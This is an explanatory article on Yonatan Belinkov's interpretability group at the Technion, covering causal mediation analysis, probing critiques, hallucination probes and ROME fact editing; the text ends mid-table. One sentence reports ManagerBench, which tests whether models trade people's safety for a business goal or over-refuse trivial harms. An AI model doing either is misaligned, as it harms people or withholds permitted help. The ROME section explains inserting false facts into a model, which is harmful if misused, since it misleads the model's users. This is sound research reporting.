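# Yonatan Belinkov's research group at the Technion: its students, collaborations and influence on interpretability

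## Who works in the group, and which methods did it start from?

Yonatan Belinkov is an associate professor of computer science at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa. His group works mainly on interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how this leads to their outputs. Most of its work is on language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group belongs to the Technion's Natural Language Processing Laboratory, whose other subjects include Hebrew and Arabic, the digital humanities, and "biological language models" that process proteins or DNA instead of sentences.

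### Belinkov, his students and his postdocs

Belinkov studied mathematics and Arabic at Tel Aviv University before his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where James Glass supervised his thesis on the internal representations of translation and speech-recognition systems. He finished in 2018, according to the Israel Young Academy, and went to Harvard as a postdoc, working mainly with the computational linguist Stuart Shieber, before joining the Technion. He returned to Harvard for the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting scholar at the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. He told Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, that he wanted to scale interpretability up to "more realistic use cases". He kept his permanent post at the Technion during the visit and invited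 applications from graduate students for 2026–27.

The Technion's *Warm Congratulations to 18 Faculty Graduates on Receiving Their Ph.D. Degrees* (2026), published that September, lists two of Belinkov's doctoral students, Hadas Orgad and Edo Dotan. Orgad, who works on detecting and correcting failures such as hallucinations (fluent but factually wrong outputs), is now a research fellow at the Kempner Institute and was one of four winners of the 2026 Blavatnik Prize for Israeli doctoral students in computer science. Belinkov supervised Dotan with the biologist Tal Pupko of Tel Aviv University. Michael Toker, who studies models that turn text into images, gave his thesis seminar, *Interpretability in Multimodal Models* (2026), in the same month, after a summer internship at Nvidia.

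The other doctoral students include Adi Simhi, who works on hallucinations and safety, and Yaniv Nikankin, who compares mechanisms across language, vision and biology. Dana Arad studies how information moves through language and vision-language models and spent part of summer 2025 in David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, the group's other main American partner. Tal Haklay develops interpretability methods for larger-scale analysis, and Tomer Ashuach works on making models forget specific knowledge.

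The Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists eight master's theses under Belinkov's name, dated 2021 to 2024. It includes no doctorates, so it is a poor guide to the group's recent years, but it gives some evidence about the early ones. Five of the theses deal with biases and shortcuts that models pick up from training data, and three with explaining what a model does. Shahar Katz, who graduated in 2024, wrote one of those three. Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University co-wrote all of Katz's later papers listed in dblp's *Shahar Katz*, his entry in an online bibliography of computer science, and Belinkov co-wrote one of them.

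Among the postdocs, Anja Reusch came from Dresden with a background in search technology and holds an Azrieli Foundation fellowship under Belinkov. Martin Tutek (2025) was at the Technion from February 2024 to February 2025 and then returned to the University of Zagreb. Aaron Mueller worked with both Belinkov and Bau as a Zuckerman postdoctoral fellow and had a Northeastern address. He is now an assistant professor at Boston University.

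Co-authorship doesn't reliably show who trained in the group. Ido Galil, for instance, wrote a paper on image generators with Toker, Orgad and Belinkov and received his Technion doctorate in the same month as Orgad, but Ran El-Yaniv supervised him. Mueller first published with Belinkov in 2021, as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins.

### Activations, probes and interventions

Understanding the group's early methods requires a few terms. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Its "small" version represents each input word as a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers of computation revise in turn. The numbers at a given layer and word position are called activations, and researchers often call a single entry in the list a neuron.

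The layers also contain attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. For each word position, a head computes a set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how much information that position takes from the others. At "she" in "The nurse examined the farmer because she", one head might put most of its weight on "nurse" and another on "farmer".

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from a model's activations alone. To test for grammatical number, a researcher would run thousands of nouns through the model, record the activations, label each noun singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe then labels new nouns correctly, the activations contain information about number. But the model may not use that information when it predicts the next word, and this possibility motivated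 much of the later work.

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an input, an activation or a weight to see how the output changes. If changing one activation and nothing else shifts the prediction, that activation has a causal effect on the prediction, which researchers can't establish with a probe, however accurate it is.

### Causal mediation analysis

The group started from causal mediation analysis, a method that predates the group. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) describes it in full. Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and Belinkov contributed equally to the paper, and Shieber was the last author. The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, lists Belinkov's affiliation as Harvard, with a footnote about his move to the Technion.

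Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, and Vig and colleagues took their definitions from a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a drug helps patients recover but also gives them headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect and an indirect one through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a text edit as the drug, a neuron or attention head as the aspirin, and the model's prediction as the recovery.

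Their main example is the prompt "The nurse said that". A model that has absorbed the stereotype will give "she" a higher probability than "he" as the next word. For a prompt $u$, the measure of bias is the ratio

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{he}\mid u)}{p(\text{she}\mid u)}$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means a stereotypical preference. For a stereotypically male job such as "doctor", the two pronouns are swapped so that the stereotypical one is always in the denominator. The *set-gender* intervention replaces "nurse" with "man" in the text, while *null* leaves the sentence unchanged.

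The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio when the word changes:

$$\text{TE}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)}-1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_u$ stands for an average over all the prompts. The other two effects need a mediator $z$, say one neuron at the position of the word "nurse". For the natural direct effect, the model reads "The man said that", but the researcher holds the neuron at the value it had for "nurse":

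$$\text{NDE}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{set-gender},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)}-1\right]$$

The natural indirect effect is the reverse. The model reads the original sentence about the nurse, while the neuron alone takes the value it would have had for "man":

$$\text{NIE}=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set-gender}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)}-1\right]$$

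This last operation replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input, and interpretability researchers now call it activation patching.

The four runs below show the arithmetic for a single prompt. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Sentence | Neuron's value comes from | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | nurse | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
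| The man said that | man | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| The man said that | nurse | 38% | 4% | 9.5 |
| The nurse said that | man | 8% | 16% | 0.5 |

The total effect is 10/0.25 − 1 = 39. The direct effect is 9.5/0.25 − 1 = 37, and the indirect effect is 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1. This imaginary neuron can double the ratio by itself, which is a large effect for one neuron among thousands. Still, nearly all of the effect of the word "man" reaches the output by other routes. In the example Vig and colleagues computed from a real model, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so the total effect was about 92.6.

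This kind of analysis suits neural networks better than patients, because a researcher can run a language model on the same sentence again with a different setting. A doctor can never observe the same person both with and without a drug, so medical statisticians need assumptions to estimate the missing outcome.

### Which parts of GPT-2 carried the bias

To study the neurons, the authors combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To study the attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" fits the stereotypical reading, in which "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the reading in which "she" is the farmer. In this example, the intervention changes "she" to "he".

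In both cases, a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect, but the part was different in each. The researchers selected heads in GPT-2 small one at a time, each time adding the head that most increased the indirect effect. Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them at once, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. One head in layer 5 attended to the stereotypical candidate, another in the same layer to the words just after it, and a head in layer 4 to the anti-stereotypical candidate. A version of the model with random weights didn't show this pattern, so it came from training, not the architecture.

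About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all the neurons together. Of these, 57% were in the first layer or the word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model starts from, before any layer has processed them). This makes sense because the association between "nurse" and "she" can be stored in the representation of the single word "nurse", while working out whom a pronoun refers to requires comparing several words.

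Heads and neurons also combined differently. For heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to only 4.0, against a joint effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, and it means that ranking neurons individually reveals little about their joint effect. Some of the gap is expected because the measure is built on ratios. Two neurons that each double the ratio score 1 apiece but 3 together, if their effects multiply. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures, including plain differences between probabilities, and report that the results held up.

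A third, surprising finding was that the direct and indirect effects for GPT-2's attention heads added up to approximately the total effect. The sum is exact in a linear model, but GPT-2 is far from linear. In every version of GPT-2 except the smallest, more of the effect passed through the heads than around them.

The claim that larger models are more biased has weaker support. On Winobias the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. On the professions it did not rise consistently with size, and was 131 in the smallest model, 97 in the second largest and 225 in the largest.

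It is also unclear how far the map of components applies beyond GPT-2. In Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, the effects were similarly concentrated in a few heads. In BERT, which fills in blanks, whether the effects were concentrated depended on how the authors scored the candidate phrases. None of the five other models had the same pattern of neurons across layers, and the authors had no convincing explanation. They treated gender as binary in the main experiments, and suggested using the method to guide the removal of bias but did not try it.

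### Subject-verb agreement

The second joint study with Shieber, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021), applied the same method to grammar, where there is a right answer. It examined how GPT-2 chooses between "is" and "are" in a sentence like "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", where matching the verb to the nearest noun would give the wrong form. Matthew Finlayson, then at Harvard, and Mueller were joint first authors, and Belinkov was last author.

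The ratio $y$ is now the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and the intervention swaps a singular subject for its plural or the other way round. The swap makes the formerly wrong verb right, so the total effect for one subject and verb reduces to

$$\text{TE}=\frac{1}{y(u_{\text{singular}})\cdot y(u_{\text{plural}})}-1$$

A hypothetical model that favours the right form by 50 to 1 for both singular and plural subjects has $y=0.02$ each time, and a total effect of 2,499. When the verb directly followed the subject, the measured effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above the values for gender bias, as one would hope for a rule of grammar. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects, because they choose the right form more often but not necessarily by a wider margin.

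The authors used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each. The effect was smaller when a phrase containing another noun, such as "behind the cars", came between subject and verb, and larger when an adverb did. The authors suspect that the adverb signals an upcoming verb, which makes both verb forms more probable, especially the correct one. GPT-2 Medium, which they examined most closely on this point, also had a stronger preference for the correct verb with plural subjects than with singular ones in every structure.

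To find where in the network the effect arises, Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons in each layer with the largest indirect effects. When subject and verb were adjacent, these effects kept growing towards the last layer. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to about zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones. Transformer-XL showed the same split, but XLNet had a single pattern for all structures. They guess that XLNet's training, which presents words in many different orders, prevents it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent words.

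Two curves are indirect evidence for two mechanisms, because they show how strong the effects are in each layer, not what the neurons compute. The researchers also checked whether the same neurons mattered in different structures. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, structures that a linguist would call similar shared more of their important neurons, although nobody had trained the model on grammatical categories. XLNet fits less well, because if it had one mechanism for everything, its structures should share most of their important neurons, but they shared fewer than in the other two models.

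Attention heads had been very informative in the study of gender bias, but they showed no consistent pattern for agreement. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) cites Finlayson and colleagues among the causal studies of mechanisms shared by different constructions, and describes attention heads as largely unexplored in such studies.

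## Do models use the information that probes find in them?

Belinkov used probes in his doctoral work but later criticized how researchers interpret them. In his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), he described problems with baselines and with the probes themselves, and noted that a model may not use the information a probe finds. He included one of his own papers, from 2017, among those that treated a probe's accuracy as a measure of how good the activations were.

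### Baselines, probe strength and causation

To interpret a probe's accuracy, a researcher needs something to compare it with. If a probe for some grammatical property is right 87.8% of the time, a classifier that always guesses the most common label might do almost as well. Several groups had also found that probes can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights. Belinkov recommends reporting a baseline of this kind as a lower bound, together with an upper bound such as the accuracy of a separate model built only to predict the property.

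Another problem is that powerful probes can memorise their training data. A probe that has learned from its examples that "dogs" is plural can label "dogs" correctly as long as the activations identify the word, even if they contain no information about grammatical number. To measure this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned every word a random label and trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could get right only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while another scores 94% and 70%. Their selectivities are 5 and 24 points, so the second probe is better evidence about the activations even though it is less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, tend to be more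 selective than complex ones.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the information in a model's activations. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a measure that also accounts for how hard the property is to learn from the activations. Belinkov thinks the choice depends on the research question.

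His main objection is that probing does not establish causation. A researcher trains the probe after the model, and nothing in this procedure connects the property it detects to the model's predictions. Researchers can test for a connection by intervening on the activations, as in the causal mediation studies with Shieber, but the results he reviews are mixed. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement, which suggests that it was using that information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and found that removing an easily probed property did not necessarily do much harm to the model's performance.

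### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the objection by training models on data in which a property could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, the researchers kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this control dataset, so it carried no information about the right answer. They trained a second set of models on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, and probed both sets for tense using new sentences.

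The probes detected tense about equally well whether or not it could help with the task. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it might have been useful, against 50% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the test for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Across four types of network, the two accuracies always differed by less than three points.

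Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense in the same type of network fell from about 82% to 61%. But models trained with and without variation in tense still gave similar results.

An automatic procedure sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels matched existing ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the control data. An experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The networks in both experiments were small and predate today's language models, but the results refute the assumption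 that a model encodes a property only if its task requires it.

### Which neurons matter

Researchers also use probes to rank neurons by how much they contribute to a property, and then judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top few. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), Antverg and Belinkov objected that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. To separate them, they tested two probes, giving each the other's ranking as well as random and reversed ones. They used a multilingual version of BERT with 768 neurons per layer and studied properties including tense, number and gender in nine languages. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own.

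They also introduced a ranking that needs no probe. For each value $z$ of a property, such as past or present, they average the activations of all words with that value to get $q(z)$. The ranking then follows the size of the differences:

$$r=\sum_{z,z'}|q(z)-q(z')|$$

To test which neurons the model uses, they shifted the top neurons from their average for one value of a property towards their average for another, for example from present to past tense, and checked which word the model produced. An intervention succeeded if the word changed only in the intended respect, so that "makes" became "made" and not "make" or "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the probe-free ranking changed 49% of the words, and 37% of all words changed in the intended way. Setting 50 neurons to zero, a common alternative, changed about 1%.

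The ranking from a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations had worked best for probing with few neurons, but it usually did worst in the interventions on this model. The probe-free ranking usually did worse than the others in probing but better in the interventions. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it. But the probe-free ranking's lead in the interventions may partly result from how they work, because the ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences between averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference.

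### Gender bias after debiasing

Orgad's early work applied this theme to debiasing. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They measured bias by comparing how often the model correctly identified each occupation for women and for men, then calculating how strongly this gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation.

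To reduce the bias, they either balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation, by dropping or repeating training examples, or removed names and gendered words from the training data. They then froze the language model and retrained only its last layer, which outputs the occupation, on the original biased data. They also used Voita and Titov's method to measure how easily a probe could learn to predict gender from the activations. Higher numbers mean that gender is easier to extract.

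| Training data | Ease of extracting gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples cut the bias by more than half, but nearly all of it came back when a new classifier was trained on the same language model. The debiasing had therefore mostly changed the last layer, and information that the debiased classifier barely used was still available to the new one. Anyone who reused this language model for another purpose could reintroduce the bias without noticing.

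Orgad and colleagues recommend the probe as a warning sign of such superficial debiasing, but the table only partly supports this. The two models with the lowest extractability had almost the same bias after retraining, although gender was twice as easy to extract from one as from the other. Across all the occupation models, extractability explained 5% of the variation in this measure of bias before retraining and 30% afterwards. The evidence is stronger for a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, where extractability explained 82% of the variation in the main measure before retraining and 71% afterwards.

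### Signs of error in the activations

Orgad's best-known paper from her doctorate, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), uses probes to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. It tests four models, all versions of Mistral or Llama 3 with seven or eight billion parameters, on ten datasets. The paper counts every kind of error as a hallucination, including arithmetic mistakes and biased readings of a pronoun.

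Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Orgad and colleagues' first finding was that detectors should read the activations at the "exact answer tokens", the ones that determine whether an answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier detectors usually read the activations at the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer tokens with simple rules and, where those failed, another run of a language model.

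The table below gives results for the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. Each number is the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The last row uses the lowest score the model assigned to any token of the exact answer, without a probe.

| Detector | Trivia | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
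| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model's own score for the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The improvement was smaller on trivia with the corresponding Llama model, where moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the score from 0.81 to 0.83. The model's own score reached 0.79 without any probe. The first row shows that the activations predict errors to some extent before the model starts its answer.

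The probes transferred poorly to other datasets. A probe trained on one dataset usually scored above 0.5 on another, but Orgad and colleagues found that this was little better than what could be achieved with the model's own scores, except between datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The improvement was small even though their measure gave credit to probes that were consistently wrong on the new dataset.

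They conclude from this that models encode truthfulness in several separate ways instead of one universal way. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a probe trained on one dataset doesn't find a signal that works everywhere. The model might still have such a signal, and the probe might be relying on something more specific to its training data.

### Right answers that the model rarely gives

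The paper's title refers to another experiment. Orgad and colleagues had each model answer the same question 30 times, with some randomness, and used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer.

On trivia questions where the instruction-following Mistral mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, using the probe to choose among its 30 answers raised accuracy from 11% to 53%. Choosing at random gave 15%. The probe looks especially good on these questions because the researchers selected them using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Across all trivia questions, the probe raised accuracy from 63% to 71%, while taking the most frequent answer gave 67%. For base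 Mistral, which had no instruction training, the probe gave 62%, slightly worse than the model's ordinary answers. On arithmetic, however, it raised the base model's accuracy from 25% to 60%.

In some cases, then, the activations distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that the model strongly prefers. Orgad and colleagues present this as a diagnosis, not a method for reducing errors. They suggest that training a model to produce likely text may override its information about what is true, but they did not test this.

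### Ignorance and error

Simhi's work deals with the related question of whether a model that gets a question wrong lacked the answer or had it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had each model answer every question six times. They counted a case as ignorance if the correct answer never appeared, assumed that the model had the knowledge if it appeared all six times, and left out the cases in between.

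They then asked the questions from the second group again with different introductions. The mildest was an instruction to be factual and precise, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test on which a mediocre score would be enough. The harshest consisted of three other questions with wrong answers, placed before the real question. The models now got between 4% and 24% of the answers wrong, depending on the model, dataset and introduction. Even a request for accuracy could cause errors. Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox when told to be precise.

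The distinction matters because errors made despite knowledge and errors due to ignorance need different remedies. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text", which corrected between 9% and 51% of the first kind and at most about 3% of the second. A large difference was likely, since one group contained only questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six. Still, the result shows that a developer who treats all hallucinations alike will waste effort on some of them. For ignorance, they recommend looking up the answer elsewhere or declining to respond. They also found that different models go wrong on different questions, so a detector works better when its training examples come from the model it will monitor.

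Many hallucination detectors rely on models being uncertain when they are wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model made with high certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. They measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above that threshold. Instruction training made the problem worse. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

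No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so we should expect some confident errors by chance. To rule out chance as the explanation, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under two introductions. Of the trivia questions that produced a confident error from Llama under either introduction, 27% did so under both, compared with about 4% for random selections of errors. This is good evidence that confident errors are systematic, though they are uncommon. If a model gets 6% of the questions wrong despite knowing the answers, and a fifth of these errors are confident, it makes such a confident error on about one question in eighty.

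Simhi has since moved from studying models' factual errors to studying their decisions. *ManagerBench* (2025) gives language models scenarios in which they must choose between achieving a business goal and keeping people safe. It also includes a parallel set in which the harm is trivial, to identify models that avoid anything that sounds harmful.

### Does an error detector need proof of use?

The error probes meet part of the standard Belinkov set in 2021. Orgad and colleagues used a simple linear probe and compared it with several methods that need only the model's output. But they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change, so their results don't show whether the models use the information the probes found.

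The best defence is that a detector only has to predict errors, and information the model ignores can predict them just as well as information it uses. Belinkov recommends interventions for measuring use, and Ravichander and colleagues criticised probes only as evidence of how a model does its task, so neither position conflicts with this defence. But a detector also has to predict errors on new kinds of questions, so the poor transfer between datasets is a more serious weakness than the missing interventions.

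The defence also doesn't cover claims about what models "know". In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The probes predicted which steps could be left out with at least 80% accuracy, better than methods based only on the text of the step. But this accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models use the information.

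Other groups' results from 2026 support using simple probes to detect hallucinations. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the signal lies mostly in the difference between the average activations for correct and hallucinated answers, the same kind of quantity that Antverg and Belinkov used to rank neurons. A standard linear probe scored 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complicated designs. When Lee and colleagues removed this one direction from the activations, detection fell to chance. This shows that the probe depends on that direction, but not whether the model's answers do. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that adding trainable inputs to a linear probe improves detection, but only on data similar to the training data, so the problem of transfer to other data remains.

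*Grounding Probes* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that probes reveal a model's hidden knowledge of its own mistakes. Its probe uses the activations of a second model that reads the answer, instead of those of the model that wrote it. The probe scored 0.894 on all the data together and 0.859 when the researchers averaged over the types of task, which removes some of the advantage of knowing that certain tasks produce more errors. They did not test a probe on the original model's activations, so it is unknown how much using a second model lowers the score, if at all. The answers in their data were also supposed to agree with a supplied document, so a second model could check them against it. When a model answers a trivia question from memory, it may still have information that no other model has.

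## What mechanisms have the students found, and can they be edited?

The group's work with David Bau on factual knowledge uses interventions instead of probes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that supply a language model's factual answers, such as "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Kevin Meng of MIT and Bau were joint first authors, and Belinkov was last author.

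### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Their method, causal tracing, adapts causal mediation analysis and runs the model three times. In the first run, the researchers run the model normally and record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer wrongly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation matters for recalling the fact.

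They traced 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each word position separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its whole name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

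To test this, they rewrote facts in a single MLP with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP has two matrices of weights, and ROME treats the second as a lookup table that turns a "key" for the subject into a "value" for what the model recalls about it. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The key $k_*$ is the average of the MLP's activations for "Space Needle" over 50 short random contexts. An optimisation procedure then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and ROME changes the matrix $W$ to

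$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it limits the damage to other facts. The researchers estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one for nearly all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer (fine-tuning) did as well on the edited prompts, but the true answer was more probable on only 40.4% of the related ones. ROME's results were similar on the six-billion-parameter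 GPT-J. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark.

### Does the location matter?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. They found that editing did not work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect for each fact, although it should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but edits within that range still worked.

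The 94.8% figure makes the objection look stronger than it is. ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change on average in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points.

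Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they consider this a different question from where to intervene. They credit it with revealing the importance of MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. The objection undermines Meng and colleagues' use of successful edits to confirm a fact's location, since an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing doesn't find the fact. Hase and colleagues discussed their conclusions with Meng and Bau.

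Both papers used short prompts with one-phrase answers, and neither edited a model larger than GPT-J. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture from GPT's.

Later papers with Bau include *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, *Sparse Feature Circuits* and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which extends ROME to many facts at once. Arad visited Bau's lab in 2025 as part of the same partnership.

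### Reading training updates as words

Shahar Katz studied how ordinary training stores a fact in a model. When a model gives the wrong answer, backpropagation calculates a gradient for each weight matrix, which specifies how to change its weights. In *Backward Lens* (2024), Katz, Belinkov and colleagues interpreted these gradients using vocabulary projection, which applies the model's output layer to an internal vector to produce a ranking of words. Researchers had already used this method on activations and weights.

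A gradient has as many entries as the matrix it changes, often millions, but it has a simple structure. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\top}\delta_i$$

Here $L$ is the error to reduce, $x_i$ is the matrix's input at token $i$, and $\delta_i$ is an error signal passed back from the later layers. So for a seven-token prompt, one only needs to read seven inputs or seven error signals.

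The error signals resemble words because each starts, at the model's output, as a weighted sum of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary. Each word's weight is its current probability $p$, except that the desired word's weight is $p-1$. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model completes "Eddy Cue is employed by" with "Apple" at 60% and "BBC" at 1%, and we want it to say "BBC". The weights are then 0.6 for "Apple" and −0.99 for "BBC". Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds the vector for "BBC" and removes some of the one for "Apple". When Katz and colleagues made this edit in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, "Apple" often appeared at the top of the projections for the last token, and "BBC" was third from the bottom.

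They call the mechanism "imprint and shift". The update adds copies of the inputs to the MLP's first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly the MLP responds to similar inputs. It then shifts the second matrix towards the desired word. If this is right, it should be possible to edit a fact without backpropagation, by adding the desired word's vector directly to the second matrix in proportion to the input at the last token. They tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced the intended answer. For related prompts, the intended answer is the original one.

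| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
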